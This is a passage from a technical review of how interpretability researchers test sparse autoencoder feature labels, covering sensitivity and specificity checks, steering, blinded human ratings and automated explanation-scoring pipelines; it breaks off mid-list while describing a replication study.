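Templeton and colleagues checked the bridge feature's sensitivity only with Wikipedia sentences in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In all six examples they display, the feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary, which is good evidence that it responds to more than an English phrase.

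That the feature fired on all six sentences is much weaker evidence of sensitivity. Each sentence defines the bridge, so these are about the easiest cases one could find. Even if the six had been a random sample of references to the bridge, a feature that fired on only 61% of such references would still fire on all six about 5% of the time. Templeton and colleagues also say that many features may represent something more specific than their displays show. Such features would often fail to fire on text chosen to match their labels.

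*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests another easy test, which is to search a corpus for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation on them. Frequent failures to fire would be a serious problem for the label. Consistent firing would be weaker evidence for it, because the feature could still miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it.

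Two months after the paper, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results, revisited the problem by having Claude rate how relevant existing texts were to a concept, then checking whether the feature fired on the relevant ones. Individual features often failed to fire even on highly relevant text, which suggested that several features together represent a broad topic, as they do for Arabic script.

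### What steering adds

Researchers steer a model by fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify as the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding the transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

This intervention tests the label independently, because the researchers wrote the label by looking at texts that activated the feature, then intervened on texts that did not. If the top examples resembled each other only by accident, there would be no reason to expect the output to match their theme. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a commentary on the work, accepts that a label is "in the ballpark" if the feature predicts the concept and also affects behaviour accordingly.

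However, steering can't establish what the weak activations mean. If a typical activation is 5% of the maximum, forcing the feature to 10 times its maximum makes it 200 times as strong as usual. The post on Templeton and colleagues' paper criticizes this choice and mentions a tenth of the maximum as the alternative. Steering at that level would test the label in the range where most of the feature's activations fall. If it had no visible effect, the weak activations might be unimportant, or their effects might be too subtle to notice in a conversation.

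Steering also doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity. Steering with a feature could make the model talk about the bridge even if the feature fires mostly on unrelated text or misses most references to the bridge. The partly random autoencoders in the study by Korznikov and colleagues are a reminder that what activates a feature may not match its effect on the model.

The interventions on the Arabic feature stayed closer to its normal range. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, even where the feature was only about half as active as in their top examples. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that other scripts also use. The researchers also held the feature at its maximum observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and they report that the change in the model's output fitted the label.

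The most careful tests of a label in Templeton and colleagues' paper concern a feature for addition in computer code. The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical programs. The feature fired on the name of a function that added two numbers, but not when the same function multiplied them. It also fired on a function that contained no addition itself but called another function that did. It stayed inactive when the called function multiplied instead.

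The researchers then gave the model a function that multiplied 1 by 2, while holding the feature at five times its maximum. The model's output was 3, with an explanation that the function returned the sum. This is better evidence than the bridge experiment, because the paired programs rule out many superficial explanations and the error is the one expected from the feature's label. But the examples are few and hand-written, so they don't show how often the feature fires on code unrelated to addition.

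### Texts that resemble a feature's examples

A feature can fail an ordinary sensitivity test because it is unreliable or because its label is too broad. Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing features without labels. For each feature, a language model wrote ten new texts to resemble 15 of the feature's own examples. Ten of those examples were among the feature's strongest, and the researchers sampled the other five in proportion to activation. Each example consisted of the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.

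They first tried giving the model automated descriptions of the features as well, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the features, apparently because some descriptions were too general. So a description that sounds accurate can be a worse guide to a feature than its raw examples.

Most features did well. Could the new texts be to blame for the 82 features that scored well on interpretability but fired on at most half of them? Human raters could distinguish 21% of the failed texts from real examples, but judged only one of 62 unrelated. Suppose a feature fired on five of its ten texts, and 21% of the five failures were bad tests. Leaving those out would raise its sensitivity only from 50% to about 56%. (Raters also found 17% of the *real* examples distinguishable, so even this correction is probably too large.)

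The test is lenient in that it counts any activation, however weak, as a success. Ignoring weak activations because of their low specificity would produce more failures.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Among autoencoders trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The trend remained after controlling for how often features fired. We would expect this if a large dictionary divides a concept among many features, each with its own gaps. Autoencoders that allowed more features to fire on each token had higher sensitivity, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found with paraphrases. The two studies used different kinds of autoencoder and different tests, so it is unclear which result holds more generally.

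### Removing weak activations altogether

To avoid the problems weak activations cause, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained autoencoders and similar networks whose features have an activation of either 0 or 1. One of their reasons was the behavior of a feature in an ordinary version with continuous activations. They sorted its activations into ten groups of equal size, from strongest to weakest. In the top seven groups, it fired in documentation inside Python code, and in the bottom three it fired in a wider range of texts unrelated to code. Because the groups are equal in size, the label "documentation in Python code" fits about 70% of the activations.

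Binary features scored better on automated tests of interpretability. To see what a top score meant, Quirke and colleagues examined one feature with perfect scores, which they had not chosen as a favourable case. Its automated description was about the verb "search" and its variants in contexts of looking for something. The feature fired on words such as "searching", "looking" and "quest", but not on several other uses of these words in the same passages. One of these was in the title of Abraham Joshua Heschel's *God in Search of Man*, which appeared in a list of books.

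The researchers partly blame the scoring method, which compared texts that activated the feature with randomly chosen texts that didn't. Most random texts contain no word for searching, so the description could separate the two groups perfectly even if the feature missed many real cases. Nobody counted how often the feature failed to fire, but the example shows that a description can get a perfect score even when a reader can find missed cases in a page of examples.

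In a language model with 135 million parameters, removing weak activations with binary autoencoders also produced more features that fired very often and had no clear meaning, including one that fired on more than half of all tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired, the binary versions lost their advantage and often scored slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent features, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove.

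However, in their own results for a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary version kept its advantage after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. That comparison used a single training run, so it doesn't refute the suspicion, but the drawback may depend on the model.

Quirke and colleagues also tested whether features with better interpretability scores had more effect on the model's predictions. They sorted one layer's binary features by score, divided them into groups that fired about equally often in total, and removed one group at a time. The effect was the same for all but two groups, which had very high scores and a larger effect. So even if a paper's showcase features are influential, the model's predictions probably depend mostly on features that would make poor illustrations.

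### Features said to track reasoning

The labels so far refer to things a reader can point to in a text, but researchers have also claimed to find features for reasoning. They usually look for them by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to the words that accompany it. Worked solutions often contain "wait" or "let's", so a feature that detects "wait" would be more active on them than on most web pages.

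They ranked features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The main experiments covered seven layers across three language models, with two collections of reasoning text for each layer. They used the top 100 features from each of the 14 combinations. The average d for these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, a medium to large difference.

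In the first test, they inserted a feature's own favourite words into ordinary web text. They might add the three tokens that activated it most, for example, or one three-token phrase. They tried several ways of doing this and kept the strongest effect for each feature. Adding up the results for all 14 combinations gives these totals (a feature can appear twice, once for each collection):

| Effect of inserting the words | Cases | Share |
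|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of features responded to the inserted words, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects, and keeping the best of several attempts makes an effect easier to find. Slightly less than half of the cases showed large effects. Still, inserting a few words often changed a feature's activation by about as much as its activation differed between reasoning and ordinary text, which is hard to reconcile with a label such as "reasoning".

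In the second test, Gemini 3 Pro tried to find counterexamples for 248 of the 364 remaining cases. It guessed what each feature was detecting, wrote ordinary text with that pattern, and paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the feature most. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if its activation was above 50% of the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds for each feature and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

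None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else. Many fired on phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This failure is more serious than the bridge feature's. The bridge label fits the strongest activations but not the weak ones. Here, text without reasoning produced strong activations, so the label would be inaccurate even if it were restricted to the top of the range.

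But the test shows only that counterexamples exist, not how common they are in ordinary text. An adversary with ten rounds can find exceptions to most rules, so even a feature that tracked reasoning correctly 95% of the time might have failed. Ma and colleagues describe their definition of a reasoning feature as intentionally strict. Running the same test on features with well-established labels would provide a baseline pass rate for comparison.

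They also offer a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might pick up the words instead of the reasoning. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

h = av₁ + bg

The direction v₁ stands for a recurring word such as "wait", while g spreads the variation between different pieces of reasoning over many other directions. The penalty for activity shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount, λ/2, and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, this amount is 0.2, so the word's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. If g is spread randomly over 100 directions, its coefficients are typically around 0.1, so most become zero. Their theorem implies that at most about 5% of g's squared length remains in this case, and less than 0.01% if there are 400 directions.

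The calculation shows how sparsity can favour a simple cue over something more varied, but it assumes that the word is the only stable direction and that reasoning has none, so it can't establish that this happened in real models. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. They also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests of single features would miss.

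Their results also show how steering can support a wrong label. Strengthening a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and produce text that looks more reflective, even if the feature has nothing to do with reflection. Strengthening each of three top features in one model lowered accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell for two of the features and stayed the same for the third. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which doesn't fit the largest drops. The features clearly affected the model, but damage from a strong intervention isn't evidence for or against a feature representing reasoning.

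### Overstated cleanness and proof of existence

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Its author compares this to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme cases but otherwise misleading. Templeton and colleagues had already said in their paper that they chose the four opening features to show that interpretable features exist. They used a separate test on random features to examine how typical those four are.

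That is a good reply to the objection that other features are messier, but it doesn't address the objection that the *displayed* feature is messier than its name. This second objection would apply even if the paper had claimed nothing about other features. Templeton and colleagues openly report the fall in specificity and argue that the strong activations influence the model most. It is still disputed whether a feature should have a name that describes perhaps a tenth of its activations.

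Whether the name is accurate depends on how it is used. According to the post, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good description for steering, where the activation is always very high. The same name is usually wrong as an account of what the model is representing when the feature is weakly active. The bridge feature therefore shows that a large model contains a direction whose *strong* activations mean something specific, across several languages and in images. The Arabic feature supports a stronger claim that depends much less on restricting attention to strong activations, but it comes from a one-layer model and concerns a concept that character codes can define.

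An existence proof also doesn't show whether another autoencoder would find the same feature. The post compares 22 safety-related features from Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary with features in the largest, and reports counterparts for only 7. This was an informal comparison of short descriptions, so it may have missed some matches, and the larger dictionary might have divided a concept among several features. The Arabic feature did reappear in a second model, but one match doesn't show how often other features would.

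That reply doesn't work for the reasoning features. A single feature is enough to show that reasoning features exist, but it has to respond to reasoning. Tests by Ma and colleagues suggest that many of the usual candidates respond instead to phrases such as "Let's break down". A paper could have presented any of these candidates with a full page of worked solutions as its strongest examples.

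## Blind ratings of randomly sampled neurons and features

Tests of individual features can't show how common interpretable features are, so some researchers pick units at random and have people rate all of them. Random sampling keeps the researchers from choosing better units. If a rater would find 40% of a network's neurons interpretable, the same will be true of about 40% of a large random sample.

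Blinding addresses a different problem. The raters in these studies are often the authors, who may hope that their new method does well, and many units are ambiguous enough for that hope to affect the verdict. A blinded rater doesn't know which model or method a unit came from. (In the BERT study, annotators instead didn't know whether the sentences were top-activating or random.)

Neither precaution changes which inputs the rater sees, so a display of only the strongest examples is still unrepresentative.

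A simple model shows why comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Suppose a rater approves clean units with probability s and messy ones with probability f. If a share π of the units is clean, the rater approves a share

r = sπ + f(1 − π)

With s = 0.9, an approval rate of 35% could mean that 31% of the units are clean (if f is 0.1) or only 8% (if f is 0.3). But if s and f are the same for two groups of units, then

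r₂ − r₁ = (s − f)(π₂ − π₁)

so the group with the higher approval rate really does contain more clean units, as long as the rater is better than chance. Blinding makes it more plausible that s and f are the same for both groups. It doesn't guarantee this, because the messy units in one group may be harder to recognize as messy.

### The Softmax Linear Units experiment

Before their work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to design language models with more interpretable neurons. They replaced the usual activation function with one they call SoLU:

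SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the neurons in a layer. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs. Each neuron then multiplies its input by its weight, so strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 produce outputs of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. The researchers hoped this would discourage the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

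The researchers trained an ordinary model and a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and picked 60 random neurons from each of the ten models. The SoLU models also had an extra normalization step. To separate its effect from SoLU's, the researchers picked 60 more neurons from a 16-layer control model that had the normalization but not SoLU, bringing the total to 660 neurons.

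Some of the authors rated the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, on which it fired strongly. Shades of red showed how active the neuron was on each token. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

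In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% without SoLU to about 60% with it. The control model's share was roughly halfway between the two, so the normalization alone may provide part of the benefit.

In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, the difference is about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't identify in two minutes. They also mention that SoLU may work less well in deep models. Giving raters more time with some of the same neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

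### Disagreement and missing counterexamples

Two of the three annotators judged about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, and the third only about 20%. All three judged around 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. When the annotators discussed their disagreement after unblinding the data, the third seemed to have applied a stricter standard, and in particular to have been less willing to ignore small activations.

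A stricter standard would normally lower both figures, but the third annotator's figure was lower only for ordinary neurons. SoLU's suppression of weak activations could explain this. An annotator who objects to weak, off-topic firings will find fewer of them in a SoLU neuron, either because the neuron responds more selectively or because those firings have become too faint to notice. Elhage and colleagues say the benefit of SoLU might be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but they hesitate to draw a strong conclusion.

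Raters also saw hardly any negative examples, meaning text that fit a neuron's theme but did not activate it. Such text appeared only if it was in the same snippet as a strong activation. The researchers acknowledge that a neuron could therefore be rated well even if it fired on only a small subset of the cases its label covered.

Learned features can have the same problem. Tian and colleagues found eight features with automated interpretability scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new texts written to resemble their examples. (For three of these, the test may have been unfair, because the new texts began immediately with the words meant to activate the feature.)

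### Why the measure failed as a design target

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. Top examples only show whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that such neurons would also tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, "at least once one begins trying to optimize for large activations to be monosemantic".

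SoLU itself illustrates how such optimization can go wrong. The extra normalization step subtracts the average of the layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, so it enlarges the outputs of a layer where everything is small. The raters saw each neuron's activation before this step, but the rest of the network receives the values after it. Consider a layer of four neurons. Concept A produces the inputs 4, 0, 0, 0, while concept B is spread over two neurons and produces 2, 2, 0, 0. For the first neuron, this gives:

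| Concept | Input | Activation shown to raters | Output after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The neuron's input is twice as large for A as for B, but its displayed activation is more than four times as large, so examples of B are less likely to appear in the top 20. After normalization, the ratio is only 1.7 to 1, so the rest of the network can still use the neuron to detect B. The neuron looks cleaner to a rater even though it is still polysemantic.

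In the approval formula, SoLU may have raised f, the chance that raters approve a messy neuron. Suppose that in both kinds of model only 10% of neurons were clean, and raters approved 90% of those. An increase in f from 29% to 57% would then explain the entire rise in the approval rate from 35% to 60%. Blinding does not prevent this, because it controls for raters' expectations, and the difference here is in the displays.

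The paper itself reported evidence of the problem. Without the extra normalization, SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, which is what one would expect if SoLU reduced superposition and superposition was useful. Adding the normalization restored the performance, and Elhage and colleagues suspected it did so partly by letting superposition back in through small activations.

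Although nobody trained the models directly on the ratings, researchers who choose between designs by looking at top examples will favour designs that clean up strong activations, whether or not the weak ones improve. Clean strong activations may go with clean weak ones in ordinary models, but that correlation doesn't have to hold in models selected this way. Elhage and colleagues still think clean top examples are worth investigating, since they may indicate that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others.

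### Rating the whole activation range

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with neurons. They divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from across them. A blinded rater, one of the authors, interpreted the whole unit and then scored intervals separately. This took a lot of work, so the sample included only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

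The rater added up points for five things:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the most active tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well does it fit the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next? | 0–3 |
| If some of those next tokens don't fit, are the effects on them clearly separated in size from the others? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

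The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question doesn't apply to a unit with full marks on the third. Bricken and colleagues considered units scoring above 8 quite interpretable, a cut-off they describe as very subjective.

The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the neuron. The neurons' median is compatible with the 35% of ordinary neurons that passed in the SoLU experiment, since a median of 0 only requires about half of the neurons to score 0. The two studies also used different models.

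The large gap between features and neurons is good evidence that features are easier to interpret, but the cut-off of 8 is lenient. An interval full of contradictory examples could in principle score 9, because up to that many points don't depend on whether its active tokens fit the interpretation. A rater who saw many such examples would probably lose confidence in the interpretation, though. A score of 12 is more informative because it requires at least 3 of the 5 points for the active tokens. At least half of the feature intervals therefore fitted their interpretation reasonably well.

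Equal intervals still underrepresent weak activations, as in the earlier worked example. Bricken and colleagues found that intervals with higher activations fitted the interpretations better, so a typical activation probably fits less well than the median interval. They suggest that a learned feature may point slightly away from the correct direction, which would make its weak activations inconsistent.

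Bricken and colleagues also excluded 168 dead features and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million examples, together 11% of the dictionary. Almost none of the very rare features seemed interpretable, and the researchers believe they are an artifact of training the autoencoder. This is a reasonable argument for leaving them out, but the scores therefore describe the remaining 3,636 features and not all 4,096.

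The blinding may also have been imperfect. Features and neurons tend to behave differently, so an author familiar with both could sometimes have guessed which was which, a problem for any blinded comparison between kinds of unit that look different. Such guesses could have exaggerated the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since the rater could not form any hypothesis about half the neurons.

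### Fifty features, and ratings by crowdworkers

In their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues relied much less on human ratings. They inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and reported that the neurons seemed significantly less interpretable, typically firing in several unrelated contexts. They gave no percentages or scoring rules for this comparison and didn't mention blinding. They then used automated scores to compare the interpretability of 100 features and 100 neurons.

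The researchers also checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. In a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers. The researchers also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning. So the autoencoder found something that reading individual neurons would have missed, though this doesn't show how clean the features are.

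*Sparse Feature Circuits*, a paper on tracing how features combine to produce a model's behaviour, used crowdworkers, who have less reason than authors to favour one kind of unit. The workers wrote a description of each unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports these averages:

| Units | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random neurons | 32.6 |
| Neurons in a circuit for grammatical agreement | 30.2 |
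| Random features | 52.8 |
| Features in a circuit for grammatical agreement | 62.3 |
| Features in a circuit for a second task | 81.5 |

Random features were again rated higher than random neurons, but their average was only slightly above the middle of the scale. This is a much weaker result than Bricken and colleagues' median of 12 out of 14, though the models, displays and raters were all different.

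The last row shows how much the selection of units can matter. The researchers chose these features for their role in a task, not for their clarity, yet the features scored almost 29 points higher than random features. That gap is larger than the one between random features and random neurons. A paper that illustrated its method with features from this circuit would make the dictionary as a whole seem clearer than it is, even if no one had looked for clear examples.

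### Blinded comparisons between types of autoencoder

Later researchers used blinded ratings mainly to check that better reconstruction did not make features harder to interpret. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced gated autoencoders, which calculate whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Half the features came from gated autoencoders and half from ordinary ones.

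The raters saw the features in random order without knowing which autoencoder or layer they came from. Because of a technical problem, they rated features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew where those came from. They decided whether there was an explanation of each feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples", and answered Yes, Maybe or No.

The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. They then paired gated features with ordinary ones that the same person had rated and that came from the same model, layer and part of the layer, so a generous rater or an unusually clear layer would affect both scores in a pair equally. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. The paper concludes that gated features are at least comparable to ordinary ones, but not definitely better.

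The advantage was 0.40 for the outputs of the neuron layers and close to zero in the other parts of the model. The tests also gave weak evidence that raters differed in their judgements. Each feature had only one rater, so the study can't measure how often two people would agree on the same feature.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used almost the same design in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) to test autoencoders in which each feature has its own learned threshold, below which its activation is zero. They compared these with two existing types, using 81 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one feature from every autoencoder, for a total of 405.

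This time the raters saw examples from the full range of activations and judged whether each feature was "mostly monosemantic". The three types received similar distributions of Yes, Maybe and No. This is decent evidence against a large difference between them, though the raters judged only 135 features of each type, spread over many layers and sparsity levels. The researchers add that it is unclear how well human ratings predict whether an autoencoder is useful.

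Both papers use human ratings to compare autoencoders. The comparisons don't establish how many features are clean, because lenient raters could give equally good scores to two autoencoders with messy features.

### People as a check on machine ratings

Several recent studies use people mostly to check language models' judgements. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) had humans and GPT-4o sort 100 random features into three categories, and the shares in each category were nearly identical. The paper also compared scores for individual features, which is a better test of agreement because two raters can produce the same shares while sorting the features differently. For most features, the two scores differed by less than 2 points. The features came from a set that had already passed a screening step, so they aren't a random sample of the whole dictionary.

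In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated whether 40 automated interpretations were plausible. They agreed on 37, with a kappa of 0.826, which is much better agreement than in the experiment with covered photographs. But the 40 features were chosen to include low, middle and high automated scores, and clear successes and failures are easier to agree on than borderline cases. Judging an interpretation plausible is also a lower standard than judging a feature monosemantic.

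*C²R* (2026) replaced ratings with predictions. Three people read explanations of 30 features and made 450 predictions each about when the features would fire. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated with the model's at 0.74. Predictions are harder to inflate than ratings because researchers can check them against the feature's activations.

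*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two language models rate sets of four generated images for 100 random features, without telling them which visualization method had made each set. The ratings measure how clearly each set suggests a common theme, so a better visualization method could raise them without any change to the features.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language models did all the blinded rating. They supplied a concept label for all 25 features from an ordinary autoencoder and for 21 of 25 (84%) from a highly compressed one. These percentages measure only how often the language models could produce a label.

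### Why the percentages can't be pooled

It would be convenient to average these results and say what share of features is interpretable. But the studies asked different questions:

| Study | Examples shown or emphasized | What the rater judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | About 20 strong snippets | Does one theme explain 80% of the strongest firings? | About 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, except in the largest model |
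| Bricken and colleagues | 11 equal activation intervals | Score out of 14 | Median of 0 for neurons and 12 for feature intervals |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | Mainly the strongest | Is there an explanation? | Gated features 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| *Jumping Ahead* | The full activation range | Is the feature mostly monosemantic? | Similar for three types of autoencoder |
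| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Texts in which the unit is active | Interpretability from 0 to 100 | Average of 32.6 for random neurons and 52.8 for random features |

The 35% for ordinary neurons and the 32.6 in *Sparse Feature Circuits* look similar but measure different things. The first is the share of neurons that passed a test, and the second is an average rating. An average of 32.6 could mean that about a third of the neurons were perfectly clear and the rest meaningless, or that all of them were slightly clear.

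The same feature label can pass or fail depending on which examples are used to judge it. The invented feature from the worked example would easily pass the 80% rule and score well on most of 11 equal intervals, but a sensible rater shown a random sample of its activations would reject the label.

The studies also differ in which features could enter the sample. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two authors rated 30 random features per autoencoder, using each feature's top 20 examples. They excluded features that never activated in 100,000 inputs, both from the sample and from the denominator of the reported percentage. They expected raters to overlook abstract features and approve some polysemantic ones.

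Such exclusions can affect the result more than the raters' mistakes do. For example, if raters approved 80% of the working features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, counting its dead features would lower the approval rate to 28%.

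## Automated scoring of whole feature dictionaries

Human raters can judge a few hundred units in a study, which is far too few to check a dictionary of millions of features. Researchers therefore give the work to language models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and tested the explanations automatically. Later pipelines follow the same steps:

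1. Run the network over a corpus and record each unit's activations.
2. Choose some texts that activate the unit and show them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation and some texts, without their activations, to a second language model, the scorer, which predicts how the unit responds.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of this pipeline. For each feature, they gave 40 examples of 32 tokens each to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, and they put the cost of explaining a million features at $200. At that price, researchers don't have to decide which features are worth explaining, but they still have to choose which texts to give the explainer and which to give the scorer.

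### Four ways to score an explanation

The most common scores differ in what the scorer has to predict.

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the unit is on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and decides which of them activate the unit.
- In fuzzing, the scorer reads texts in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.
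- In purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation. Researchers then check whether the texts that express it are the ones with the highest activations.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Purity uses average precision. One sorts the texts by activation, strongest first, and at each text that expresses the concept calculates the share of texts so far that express it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If only the third of four texts doesn't express the concept, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, which average 0.92. If only the first doesn't, they are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.64. A text that doesn't express the concept lowers the average more the higher it ranks.

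Paulo and colleagues prefer detection and fuzzing to simulation. They argue that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so an explanation mostly has to predict whether the feature fires at all. Using both scores also helps diagnose bad explanations. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

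A meaningful feature can get a low score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features, they instead propose scoring an explanation by how well it fits the text a model writes while researchers intervene on the feature.

### Which texts the scorer sees

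According to Paulo and colleagues, the standard practice for simulation was to mix a unit's strongest examples with texts drawn at random from the corpus. This "top-and-random" sampling keeps the sample small, whereas a purely random sample would need to be very large to include enough activations of a rare feature. However, it includes hardly any weak activations or near misses, because the top examples test the explanation where it is most likely to be right and the random texts are mostly unrelated to it.

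Random negatives make detection too easy for the same reason. Suppose a feature fires in one text out of 1,000, and its explanation fits all of those texts but also 1% of the others. A scorer that applies this explanation to equal numbers of activating and random texts will be right 99.5% of the time on average. With ten random texts, there is a 90% chance that it makes no mistakes. Yet in a corpus of 100,000 texts, the explanation fits 100 that activate the feature and 999 that don't, so 91% of the texts it fits are false positives. This is how the description of the "search" feature in the study by Quirke and colleagues could get perfect scores despite missed cases.

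Sampling every text at random causes the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has only about a 1% chance of including either. If it includes neither, an explanation that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score, because it correctly predicts that the feature does not fire on any token in the sample.

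Explanations also depend on which activating texts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues report that explanations written from the strongest examples alone are often concise and accurate for those examples, but fail to describe the rest of the activations. Sampling randomly from all activating texts gives explanations that cover more of the range but sometimes describe the strongest examples less well. When they divided the activations into deciles and showed the explainer examples from each, the explanations were sometimes too broad to be informative.

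Sampling texts from a feature's whole activation range doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If the feature's weak activations are a mixture of unrelated things, a short explanation has to be wrong about many of them or vague about all of them. A low score on texts from the whole range is then correct, and a high score on only the strongest texts hides how poorly the explanation fits the weaker ones.

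The corpus affects which features receive a score. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B, about 30% fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, and 15% never fired. In a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figures were 15% and 1%. A feature that looks dead or too rare to score in one study may therefore fire regularly in another that uses a different corpus.

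### A hundred features against a hundred neurons

When Templeton and colleagues ran a pipeline of this kind on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, the features scored higher on average.

As with human ratings, the comparison between features and neurons is more reliable than either group's average. It would still be misleading if overly easy texts raised one group's scores more than the other's. This is possible because features are usually active much less often than neurons, so a random text is more likely to be a trivial negative for a feature than for a neuron.

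High scores also don't show that a network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that features of untrained networks scored close to those of trained ones.

### Scoring the same features again

For an individual feature's score to be useful, repeating the measurement should give roughly the same answer. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 randomly chosen active features in each experiment and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

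- the corpus, which was either the Pile (a broad collection used to train the autoencoders), general web pages from a dataset called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub;
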